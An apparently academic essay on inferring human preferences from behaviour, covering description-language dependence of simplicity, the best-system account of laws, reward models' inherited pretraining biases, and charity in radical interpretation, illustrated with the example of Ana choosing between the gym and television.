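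Armstrong looks for candidates in how people decide that something is a bias. In *Normative assumptions answers emotions and narratives*, he imagines three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more after the seller compliments them than after the seller insults them. In the third, the compliment or insult and the sale are broadcast to the world. The pattern of behaviour is the same, but he considers the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. He concludes that judgements of rationality depend largely on what people think should not matter, which includes random numbers in a calm room but not public humiliation. He suggests teaching a learner to recognise strong emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it interprets what they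 say, but admits that different cultures would fill in the details differently.

How many such assumptions a learner needs is an open question. In the optimistic case that Armstrong describes, a few labelled examples are enough for it to understand what people mean by a preference, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and encyclopedias. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. The moral preference for purity, for instance, reuses part of disgust, and anchoring looks formally very similar to a taste. The learner could then predict every sentence in a psychology paper without treating any of them as information about what people want. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, just as it does not help a system classify pictures correctly if its examples are wrongly labelled.

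### The dispute since 2019

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture since Kokotajlo's reply. Experiments have tested a different question. Rohin Shah said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020) that training a planner and a reward together only to match human behaviour gives "nonsense", as he and his colleagues found when they removed the initial training on optimal planners. Their learner was not searching for the shortest program, so its failure doesn't show what such a search would find.

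Recent formal work mostly begins by assuming a type of planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies people who weigh the cost of paying attention against what they want. It gives a set of linear inequalities that hold exactly when someone's choices fit this description. An observer can use them to infer both the person's wants and the cost of attention, but only as a range of possible answers for each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call for models that reflect the limits of human reasoning. They note that Boltzmann rationality does not, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

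## How the description language decides what counts as simple

Armstrong and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the model of a person that people would endorse is also the shortest. But a model's length depends on the language used to describe it, so changing that language's basic words may change which models are shorter.

We have assumed so far that Models B and D each take 15 bits to describe. Suppose the observer's language has a basic word for temptation. We can then describe Model B without spelling out what it means for Ana to give in to television, which we can assume saves 3 bits. Under a prior of 2^(−length), Model B is now 2³ = 8 times as probable as Model D. If the language instead has a basic word for keeping a booking, Model D takes 12 bits and is 8 times as probable as Model B. In a language with neither word, each model might take 25 bits.

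The table gives each model's total cost for the twenty evenings, in bits, with a weight of w = 1 on description length.

| Basic words in the language | A | B | C | D | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed so far | 21.23 | 16.48 | 20 | 16.48 | B and D tie |
| "Temptation" | 21.23 | 13.48 | 20 | 16.48 | B |
| "Keeping a booking" | 21.23 | 16.48 | 20 | 13.48 | D |
| Neither | 21.23 | 26.48 | 20 | 26.48 | C |

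In the language with neither word, the bare list of what Ana did is the best summary. More evidence can correct this. After eight more evenings of the same kind, Models B and D take about 27.1 bits each, fewer than Model A at 27.7 or Model C at 28. But more evenings can't correct the 8 to 1 odds between Models B and D, because those two models make the same predictions.

### The invariance theorem

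Mathematicians have a standard answer to the worry that simplicity depends on language. Call a language *universal* if we can write a translator in it for any other programming language. For any universal languages U and V, and any object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V),

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest translator that lets U run programs written in V. To prove this, take the shortest program for x in V and put the translator in front of it. The result is a program for x in U. The same inequality holds with U and V exchanged, so the two complexities of x differ by at most a constant, which depends on the languages but not on x. This is the *invariance theorem*.

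The theorem is reassuring for prediction. *Solomonoff induction* is an ideal method that predicts a sequence by considering every program that could produce it and giving shorter programs more weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when a computable rule fixes the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the language therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

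It is much less reassuring when we compare two preference models. A change from U to V can lengthen Model B by up to K_V(U) bits and shorten Model D by up to K_U(V) bits, so the gap between them can shift by as much as

K_U(V) + K_V(U).

A change of description language is certain to preserve the order of two models only if the gap between them is larger than the combined length of the two translators. Switching from the language with "temptation" to the one with "keeping a booking" moves the gap by 6 bits, from 3 bits in Model B's favour to 3 bits in Model D's. Translators between real programming languages are far longer than 6 bits. If two translators took 500 bits each, they would leave open the order of any two models less than 1,000 bits apart. In prediction, the evidence against a wrong hypothesis grows until it exceeds any constant, but no such evidence builds up between models that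 make the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's requirement that a language be c-reasonable does not settle the matter, since languages with either word could meet it.

### The search for a natural language

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example of how the length of the shortest description depends on the choice of computer. On an ordinary universal computer, the shortest program that prints the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes about a million bits. But we could build a second computer that prints this record when its input is 0. If the input begins with 1, it ignores the 1 and treats the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is also universal, but on it the program for the record is one bit long.

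We can do the same in Ana's case by letting the input 0 stand for the whole of Model B and putting a 1 in front of every other description. Model B now takes 1 bit and Model D takes 16, which makes Model B 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as probable as Model D.

Such a language looks rigged, and Müller tried to explain why mathematically. The second computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary computer needs the entire record, a million bits, to imitate the second. Perhaps unnatural computers are in general those that are hard for other computers to imitate. To turn this into a measure, Müller feeds random bits to a universal computer. After each bit, the computer treats the remaining input exactly as some computer would, possibly a different one, so the input produces a random walk from computer to computer. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each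 computer in the long run, we could use those shares as weights and average an object's complexity over all languages.

Müller proves that no such shares exist. There is an infinite chain of universal computers in which each computer is a slightly altered copy of the one before. Each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the chain. A walk that starts at the first computer has at least a 28.9% chance of following the chain forever.

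Some restricted sets of computers do have stable shares. But renaming all the outputs of the computers in such a set produces another set that is just as good and has different shares. Müller concludes that any method of removing the dependence on language will leave at least this ambiguity. In Ana's case, one such renaming swaps the descriptions of Models B and D, and nothing in the mathematics of computers determines which of the two should have the short code.

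### What a bad language can do

Leike and Hutter study how a badly chosen description language harms AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI predicts using a prior over all computable environments, based on program length, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a *dogmatic prior* for any computable policy. This prior puts much of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI will then follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that departing would not end its rewards, and its belief that it would stays exactly as strong as before. In a task that rewards correct predictions of random-looking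 bits, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets one bit in three right, when guessing would get one in two.

One safeguard would be to accept a language only if short translators exist between it and a trusted reference language. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference language. The safeguard may also exclude few bad languages. By their figures, if the policy only has to have an expected reward above a thousandth of the maximum, a dogmatic language needs only 10 extra bits to run programs written in the reference language. The translator in the other direction is little longer than a description of the policy, which is short for a policy such as "do nothing". They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since what counts as intelligent depends on the language.

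AIXI's problem comes from actions it hasn't tried, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can reduce it. Exploration wouldn't help a learner that is unsure about Ana's preferences, because it would only reveal more of her policy.

### Lewis's predicate F

Philosophers met the same problem in the best-system account of laws. *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* (Wheeler, 2016) sets out an argument that Lewis gave in 1983. For any system S, however long, we can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S holds. The single axiom "everything is F" then has the same content as S. Since any system can be made this short, simplicity requires no loss of strength, and the best system may as well describe the world completely. Every true regularity follows from a complete description,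 so even an accidental one, such as "every coin in this pocket is silver", would count as a law.

The same trick works for descriptions of people. Suppose we define "gymmish" to mean "having Model B's reward and planner". Then "Ana is gymmish" states all of Model B in three words, and a defender of Model D can coin a word that makes that model just as short to state.

Lewis measured a system's strength by how many possible worlds it rules out. "Everything is F" can rule out every world except ours, so it can count as strong on this measure even though it seems to tell us nothing. Wheeler points out that if we instead require a strong system to inform us about things like atoms and quarks, we have already assumed a way of dividing up the world, which a defender of F can reject.

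### Natural properties

Lewis's remedy was to restrict the vocabulary. He held that a small class of properties is *perfectly natural*, meaning that they mark the real divisions in the world, and he required a system's axioms to mention only these properties. Loewer (2007), in *Laws and Natural Properties*, lists charge, mass and spin as Lewis's examples of likely candidates. F is not perfectly natural, so this rule excludes the trivial system.

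Loewer develops an objection to Lewis's account that Bas van Fraassen first raised. Suppose physicists find a final theory that is true, simple, informative and better than any rival by every standard of physics, but its basic terms do not refer to perfectly natural properties. On Lewis's account, this theory could be wrong about which truths are laws. Someone who knew every particular fact, in every possible language, still could not tell what the laws were without knowing which words named natural properties. Loewer sees no reason to tie the aims of physics to a distinction that physicists cannot detect.

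Ana's case raises a further difficulty, because neither temptation nor a booking is a property like charge. Their definitions in terms of particles would both be enormously long, and nobody knows which would be longer. Lewis thought that naturalness comes in degrees and helps to fix what people's words and thoughts are about, so he could have called temptation more natural than the wish not to waste a booking. But that would be a claim about the question on which the two models differ.

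### Laws relative to a vocabulary

In 2009, Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed doing without a privileged vocabulary. On their *better best system account*, each choice of basic kinds has its own best system and so its own laws. "Everything is F" is a law relative to F, but relative to mass, charge and spin, the kinds physicists care about, the best system might contain Schrödinger's equation instead.

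Wheeler objects that this leaves no way to settle disputes between people with different vocabularies. Cohen and Callender reply that such people usually share some terms. An astronomer who believed the planets circle the Earth and one who believed they circle the Sun could agree on what they saw in the sky and ask which system summarised it best. Wheeler doubts this is enough, because each astronomer wants to systematise a redescription of the sky that the other does not accept.

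Models B and D make the same predictions about Ana in the terms they share, which are evenings, bookings, television and the gym. Those terms could serve as neutral ground, but they give no basis for choosing between the models. Ana wants the gym relative to a vocabulary that includes temptation and television relative to one that includes keeping a booking, so her friend still has to decide whether to book without a neutral account of what she wants.

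Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work for a Theory of Universals*, distinguish this view from two others that also start from a speaker's vocabulary. On the first, we judge each claim about laws in the language of whoever makes it. "Ana wants the gym" could then be true when her friend says it and false when her flatmate does. On the second, we judge all claims in our actual language, including claims about people who speak differently. This gives a single answer, but only because we have chosen "our" language in advance. They also separate the choice of language from the choice of measures for simplicity and strength. Sider notes that the theory remains schematic without those measures.

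### Choosing the language and the theory together

In Loewer's alternative, the *package deal account*, every pair of a language and a true theory written in it is a candidate, and the winner is the pair that best meets the standards physicists have developed for a final theory. The winning pair determines both the laws and the properties that matter to science. "Everything is F" loses because nobody can extract any information from it or use it to explain anything. A later version, in Loewer (2020), *The package deal account of laws and properties (PDA)*, also requires simple and systematic principles that connect the theory's basic terms to less fundamental matters, as when the motions of molecules are connected to the temperature of a gas. This prevents a theory from looking simple by hiding its complexity in the definitions of its terms.

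That requirement would exclude "gymmish", which is uninformative about Ana without a long definition. It is less useful for choosing between "temptation" and "keeping a booking", since both connect with ordinary behaviour in fairly simple ways.

Wheeler asks how physicists could compare pairs in different languages. Loewer suggests starting from present scientific English and allowing changes that scientists agree are improvements. But scientists who favour different final languages would recommend different changes, each judging improvement from their own starting point. The virtues that Loewer adds to simplicity do not clearly help, because how informative a theory is also depends on how we divide up the world. Physicists can at least appeal to a long tradition of agreement about good theories, whereas people who study human motives work in several traditions. For example, an economist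 may treat a cost of wasted bookings as basic, and a clinician may treat temptation that way.

### Compression across languages

Wheeler proposes treating simplicity as compression. The best system gives the shortest description of all the data, as Kepler's laws replace a thousand years of planetary positions with a few starting values and some rules. Wheeler accepts that the length of the description still depends on the language, but appeals to the invariance theorem, by which a change of language alters the length by at most a constant, to make comparison possible in practice. That constant may be small compared with the differences between rival systems that compress an entire universe, but it is not small compared with the difference between Models B and D.

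The Global Best-System Account goes further and claims to rank systems in a way that does not depend on anyone's choice of basic concepts. It compares systems across the languages of all the competitors, taking into account the length of the translations between them. F loses its advantage because its translation into any rival's language is as long as the system F abbreviates.

The comparison has a drawback, which a simplified version shows. Suppose each model of Ana is scored by its total length in all the competitors' languages. With one language that has "temptation" and one that has "keeping a booking", Models B and D both score 12 + 15 = 27 bits and tie. If a third model is added, with a language in which Model B takes 16 bits and Model D takes 13, the totals become 43 and 40. Model D now wins, though neither model has changed and the third model may be a poor account of Ana. In the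 full version, too, a new competitor with a new language can break a tie between two old ones. The result no longer depends on one favoured vocabulary, but it may depend on which vocabularies are represented.

### The features a learner can use

In practice, engineers choose much of the description language when they write a learner. In maximum-entropy IRL, for instance, the inferred reward can depend only on the features they list, and each feature included adds one number to the description.

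Suppose the only feature for Ana is watching television. The learner matches her average, 15 evenings out of 20, and so arrives at Model A. If we add "wasted booking" to the list, the same procedure finds that she likes television and dislikes waste, as in Model D. (Because her record then has no exceptions, the procedure needs a penalty to stop the weights from growing without limit.) No list of features will lead the learner to Model B, because Model B differs from Model D in its planner, which is not a feature.

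A longer list of features is less likely to omit something important, but it also allows more reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. One advantage of features is that people can inspect them. For example, a preference model by Go and colleagues scores text on 13 fixed features and learns only how much weight to give each.

### Theory of mind as a vocabulary

People interpret behaviour using what psychologists call a *theory of mind*, the ability to understand others in terms of beliefs, wants and mistakes. Armstrong argues that dividing someone's behaviour into preferences and lapses takes little further information with this theory, but is complicated without it. Since we cannot switch the theory off, the sensible division will always feel simple to us, however long its description is in a programming language.

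We can write this as

K(p, R) ≤ K(M) + K(p, R | M) + a small constant,

where M is the human theory of mind and K(p, R | M) is the extra length of the planner-reward pair for someone who already has it. Introspection tells us only that K(p, R | M) is small. A learner that starts without M has to pay for K(M) as well, and nobody has written M down to find out how long it is.

Kokotajlo's reply, that a long pair may still be the shortest, is stronger when a learner studies many people, because the learner can describe M once and use it for all of them. But an indifferent planner could also use M to compute a policy while ignoring the reward. Sharing M shortens the description of the vocabulary of wants per person, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner attaches those wants to the reward.

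### Pretrained networks as priors

The question of vocabulary arises in current practice with reward models. A reward model is a neural network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well. They usually build the reward model by adapting an existing language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text which words go together and which answers are likely.

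In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this earlier learning remains. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They classified the words using psychologists' lists of words about *agency*, meaning individual achievement and freedom, and *communion*, meaning relationships with others.

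Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on 27 prompts about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just how familiar the words are. The differences were medium-sized. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

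Because these ten models came from different training runs, the researchers also trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another data set, more data reduced the final gap, and overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000. An outside team's models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, but that team used a regulariser designed to preserve some of the original network's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

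The starting network thus acts much like a prior, which evidence weakens but does not quickly remove. It also affects the final language model by a second route. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, and the ideal result of such training is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where x is the question, y the answer, π₀ the original language model, r the reward and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule with π₀ as the prior. If π₀ gave every answer the same probability, it would be the Boltzmann formula.

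Christian and colleagues also used this equation in reverse. The log ratio of two language models' probabilities gives the reward that would turn one model into the other, up to scale and a constant for each question. They weighted this log ratio towards answers that at least one model was likely to give, and compared Gemma 2 with Llama 3 models in 21 combinations of sizes. In all 21, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The same split between agency and communion appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training.

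The study compares reward models with one another, not with the people who supplied the comparisons. It is good evidence that the choice of starting network changes what a learner concludes about people, but it does not show which network comes closer to what those people value. Nearly all the evidence comes from one-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer ones.

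### Preferences written as principles

An engineer can inspect what a learner has concluded by having it expressed in English. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a compression problem. Given a set of choices between pairs of texts, the method searches for a *constitution*, a list of at most n principles, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. Agreement with the choices measures fit, and the limit n replaces an exchange rate between simplicity and fit.

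Their algorithm prompts a language model to generate principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how well it predicts the choices. It then discards principles that do not help or that apply to less than 10% of the data, and keeps the n best.

In one test, the researchers reversed 65 human choices, so that the data favoured the answers people had rejected. The language model GPT-4o matched only 27% of a separate set of reversed choices without a constitution, but 66% with a constitution drawn from the 65. A larger test with 324 choices gave similar figures, 34% and 61%. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o's constitutions to an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did no better than chance. Anthropic's Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not as well as GPT-4o.

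So a short list of principles is only part of a description of someone's preferences. The rest is in the model that reads the list, as the meaning of "gymmish" is in its definition. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that a principle may match people's choices without having guided them.

They also used the method to look for biases. The algorithm produced 400 candidate principles, and the researchers picked out by hand the ones that looked like biases. One of these, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", applied to about 97% of the choices in two large collections, and correctly predicted 57.1% of those choices in one and 57.7% in the other. People may have wanted longer answers or mistaken length for quality, but the principle is equally short and accurate either way.

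## Charity and rationality as standards of interpretation

Most of us would have an opinion about whether people wanted longer answers or mistook length for quality, because we have expectations about what people want and how sensibly they act. *Charity*, the principle of interpreting people as largely reasonable, is a normative assumption. Unlike a preference for short descriptions, it concerns the content of a person's wants.

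### Karl and the physical facts

David Lewis set out the problem of *radical interpretation* in a 1974 essay. We know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his body moves, what reaches his senses and what would have happened in other circumstances. We know nothing yet about his mind, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner starts with less information, only the policy, but it also has less to infer because it can leave a person's beliefs inside the planner.

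*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) explains the essay's two main principles. *Rationalisation* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. What he does at a given time should have the highest expected utility of all his options, or tie for it. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how probable Karl thinks each one is.

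The essay's principle of charity requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis suggested spelling this out by comparing Karl with us. Some common way of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Similarly, some common set of basic values should produce our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his beliefs. Karl's desires can therefore differ from ours because his life has taught him different things.

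The correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies the principles of charity and rationality together. If several tie, there is no fact about which of them is right. The meanings of Karl's words come later, because Lewis accounted for linguistic conventions in terms of what speakers believe, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*.

In later work Lewis reorganised these ideas into principles of fit and principles of humanity. Let P(w) be the probability Karl gives to a possible world w before he has any evidence, and U(w) the value he places on it. In a simplified version, P and U fit Karl if, for every course of evidence e that he might receive, what he would then do maximises

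Σ P(w | o, e) U(w)

over his options o. The rule covers evidence he never receives because some attitudes never show. In Elliott's example, Karl may be afraid of clowns even if the circus never comes to town.

Lewis argued that very different pairs of beliefs (P) and desires (U) can fit a person's behaviour equally well. To choose between them, he used principles of humanity, which limit what a person can intelligibly want or believe. Examples of unintelligible desires are a basic craving for a saucer of mud, and a basic desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. These limits are presumptions that strong enough evidence can overturn.

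### Which readings of Ana survive

Simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward from its reverse, but charity can do so easily because the two contain very different wants. The reversed reward often contains wants that we would find bizarre, such as wanting to be hurt. The reversed planner also makes the person act against their wants, which counts against it under Rationalisation.

| Reading of Ana | Does she act on her strongest want? | Are her wants intelligible? | Result |
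|---|---|---|---|
| Model D: likes television, dislikes waste | Always | Yes | Stays |
| Model B: wants the gym, gives in to television | Only with a booking | Yes | Stays if we allow for weakness |
| Model D reversed: dislikes television, enjoys waste | Never | Hardly | Excluded |
| Model B reversed: wants television, but a booking makes her go | Only without a booking | Yes | Stays if we allow for a sense of duty |
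| She wants nothing | She has no wants | No | Excluded |
| She wants whatever she does, including burning her toast | Always | No | Excluded |

Inferring preferences from behaviour requires both charity and rationality. Someone who burns her toast because she wants to is acting perfectly rationally, so only charity about her wants rules out that interpretation. Only charity also rules out the interpretation that she wants nothing, because if every option has the same value to her, whatever she does maximises her expected utility.

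Charity therefore removes the three degenerate pairs and the reverse of Model D, which improves on simplicity. Three readings remain, all describing familiar kinds of people, and they still imply conflicting advice for her friend about booking classes.

### Why observing more choices does not replace charity

Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved *representation theorems* about people with consistent preferences. If someone's preferences meet certain conditions, such as not being circular, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one set of values apart from the choice of scale, under which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If choices also reveal preferences, enough choices seem to determine both beliefs and desires, so an observer might hope to avoid charity by collecting them.

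Elliott (2021) argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that they do not, and gives an example that we can adapt to Ana. Suppose her friend takes the same gym class and will never let Ana find out how much the friend enjoys her company. We compare two readings of what Ana believes and wants.

| How much the friend enjoys her company | Not at all | A little | A lot | Value of going |
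|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind Ana: probability | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | |
| Kind Ana: value | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Spiteful Ana: probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | |
| Spiteful Ana: value | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Kind Ana hopes her friend enjoys her company and thinks her friend probably does, while spiteful Ana hopes to be a nuisance and thinks she probably is. Going is worth 7 to both, so both will go if television is worth 5. New evidence will not separate them, because nothing Ana could observe would change the relative probabilities of the three possibilities.

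Rationalisation cannot exclude the reversed reading on which Ana is spiteful, because spiteful Ana pursues her wants perfectly well and her beliefs compensate for the reversal. Charity easily excludes this reading, since we expect people to wish their friends well and to think that a friend who books them a class probably likes their company.

Using Ramsey's method, the observer would offer Ana a bet that pays out if the friend enjoys her company a lot. Kind Ana would put her chance of winning at 1/2, and spiteful Ana at 1/6. But someone would have to know the friend's feelings to settle the bet, and Ana would learn them from the payment. The observer would also have to describe the bet in words Ana understands, which requires already knowing what her words mean. The philosopher Donald Davidson, who worked on the same problem as Lewis, rejected Ramsey's method for this reason.

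Savage's theorem likewise assumes that we know how a person sees the options. It treats an act as a rule that gives a consequence for each state of the world. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the modeller draws up the lists of acts, states and consequences, and the person may divide things up differently. The observer may list an evening as exercise when Ana sees it as time with her friend.

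Savage's theorem also requires people to have preferences about impossible acts, including acts that have the same consequence whatever happens. A recent version needs only two such acts, but each would still have to produce the same consequence whether a meteorite killed everyone or humanity survived for another 200,000 years.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids these demands, but its theorem leaves more undetermined, because preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its value. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who hopes for a successful career. Her preferences may not determine whether she thinks success with snow in London is more likely than success with snow in Copenhagen. They conclude that every existing theorem leaves too much undetermined, sets conditions that real people cannot meet, or needs information that the physical facts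 do not supply.

Inferring preferences from choices is also unreliable. In an example from Elliott's 2023 paper, Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to continue and let the other rider move, and least of all to stop. To find out how he ranks the last two, we would have to prevent him from changing lanes and see what he does. But once Karl learns that he cannot change lanes, he may stop because he suspects that the other cyclist cannot change lanes either. Removing the option has changed his beliefs, so we cannot infer his original preference from his new choice.

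Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think this undermines Lewis's project, which they take to depend on Jeffrey's theorem. Elliott replies that Lewis never expected preferences alone to settle a person's beliefs and desires, which is why he added the principles of humanity. Elliott seems right, given how often Lewis insisted on such principles. But the dispute is about what Lewis needed, and both sides agree that the theorems cannot determine on their own what a person believes and desires.

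### Making people as rational as possible

If we should interpret people as reasonable, perhaps we should interpret them as being as reasonable as possible. In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci call this view *Rationality-Max* and attribute it to Lewis, Robert Williams and Adam Pautz. It holds that the correct beliefs and desires to attribute to a person are those that jointly maximise how rational the person's beliefs are given the evidence of their senses, and how rational their actions are given those beliefs and desires.

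Under Model B, Ana acts against her stronger want on 15 of her twenty evenings. Under the reverse of Model B she does so on 5, and under Model D on none, so Rationality-Max selects Model D. It would do the same for anyone whose apparent weakness we could redescribe as a reasonable want, so it would almost never imply that a person had given in to temptation.

Buchanan and Dogramaci develop their objection as a dilemma about whether the same evidence can make more than one belief rational. Suppose it can. Karl has found a few green emeralds in a quarry. A bold Karl expects the next one to be green, while a cautious Karl is unsure. Both look for it, the bold one because he loves green emeralds and the cautious one partly because he would also love a blue one. The two could act alike in every circumstance and be equally rational, so their evidence, actions and rationality do not explain why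 their beliefs differ.

Suppose that Karl's evidence makes only one set of beliefs rational. An interpreter can attribute those beliefs to him, then add whatever desires make his actions sensible. This interpretation makes Karl perfectly rational, which is absurd for an ordinary person.

A defender could reply that some desires, such as the craving for mud, are irrational in themselves, so an interpreter who attributes them to someone makes that person out to be less rational. Buchanan and Dogramaci doubt that there are any such desires outside morality. Even if there are a few, they would not account for all the irrationality in ordinary lives. Ana's case supports their view, since liking television is not irrational in itself and nothing would stop the interpreter from attributing it to her.

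Elliott argues that Lewis never held this view. Lewis distinguished the ideal standards we would like to meet from the lower ones people usually meet. He thought ordinary psychology credits people only with "a modicum of rationality", and he warned against interpretations that make them too rational. Someone can therefore reason imperfectly and still be a completely typical person.

This reading of Lewis does not rule out Model B, because ordinary psychology includes temptation. But the interpreter has to know which lapses to expect and how often, and Lewis only sketched the principles for working this out. In Bayesian terms, expectations about people's lapses are a prior over planners, and limits on which wants are intelligible are a prior over rewards. Charity grounds these priors in ordinary psychology but does not specify the probabilities.

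### Williams's appeal to good reasons

Williams keeps the idea of maximising rationality but takes rationality to involve much more than consistency. In his 2020 book, and again in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, he holds that the correct interpretation is the one that gives a person the best reasons, including moral ones, for their beliefs and actions.

Williams (2016) shows in *Representational Scepticism* why consistency is not enough to settle what someone believes and wants. In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end to send them flying towards him. We would say that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in a normal world. But he might believe that the world is normal only within a few hundred miles of him, and care about being rich only in a world like that. Both explanations make his action equally rational, and Williams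 argues that a strange explanation of this kind is available for everything Karl might do, at least on Jeffrey's theory of rational choice. If we require good reasons as well as consistency, we can reject the strange explanation, because Karl's evidence gives him no good reason to believe that the world is normal only near him.

The same approach can narrow down how strong a person's desires are. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, and says it would be irrational for this preference to be as strong as a preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death. When several interpretations are equally consistent, his theory selects the one that attributes desires closest to those the person ideally ought to have. This works only if there are facts about what is worth wanting, and how much, which many philosophers deny.

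How the theory applies to Ana depends on how it combines the two kinds of rationality. Suppose exercise really is better for her than television. Model B then gives her better wants than Model D does, but less consistent conduct. In the version that Williams presents, consistency comes first and the quality of the wants only breaks ties, so the theory favours Model D. He also mentions a version that could favour Model B, because it lets an interpreter give up some consistency for a large enough improvement in the wants. The interpreter then has to decide how much consistency a given improvement is worth, much as Lewis's account of laws requires a way to weigh simplicity against strength.

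Williams now thinks that the 2020 account leaves out pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which he would count among the facts that an interpretation has to make sense of. He imagines Bob, who hates running and nearly everything else to varying degrees, and a second man who loves all these things but ranks them in the same order. Their lives are as alike as possible, and they make the same choices. Since they appear to have the same reasons, the account would assign them equally strong desires, although one is miserable and the other delighted.

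This addition would help determine whether Ana enjoys television or merely finds it less unpleasant than the gym, a question her choices leave open. It would be less useful for choosing between Models B and D, because a person who gives in to television may still enjoy it.

### Other people like Karl

In Lewis's postscript, what Karl wants depends on the role that his inner state usually plays in people of his kind. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, explains this by comparing Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In every normal calculator of that model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. In the faulty one, the same state has different effects. We still say the faulty calculator has that number in the register, because that is what the state means in the model as a whole.

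An interpreter should look for a scheme that assigns beliefs and desires to physical states, and score it across many people, many times and circumstances that never arose.

Suppose researchers could identify the state Ana is in when she stays on the sofa, and found it in thousands of other people. Suppose also that most of them had planned that morning to exercise, had paid for classes they then missed, and were grateful when a friend insisted they go. The best scheme might then classify the state as giving in, which would make Model B true of Ana even if she had never made such plans.

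Lewis's approach also allows one person to be very irrational without making irrationality normal. Even the reverse of Model D could be true of somebody whose inner states worked in the opposite way to everyone else's. But on Lewis's view it could not be true of people in general, because such exceptions are necessarily rare.

The bold and cautious Karls may differ in the same way. If they are in different inner states, and those states usually play different roles in other people, the two Karls can have different beliefs even though they always act alike. Buchanan and Dogramaci's example therefore seems less damaging to this version of Lewis's theory than to Rationality-Max.

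Interpreting a whole population still requires charity, however, to reject the reading that reverses everyone's wants and everyone's planner.

The interpreter also has to decide who belongs to a person's kind. Ana is a human being, a gym member and perhaps a poor sleeper, and the best schemes for these groups may disagree about what her state means. Lewis accepts that her wants would then be indeterminate. He suggests that we could credit a person only with what the best schemes agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them assigns, in which case Ana might both prefer the gym and prefer television. He even allows that human brains might differ so much that the relevant kind contains only Karl, as he is and as he might have been.

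### Whose idea of reasonable?

In 1974 Lewis compared Karl's values with "ours", meaning those of human beings. But human beings disagree about what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that charity, as we ordinarily understand it, depends on who is interpreting. Three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret the same woman charitably and reach three different results.

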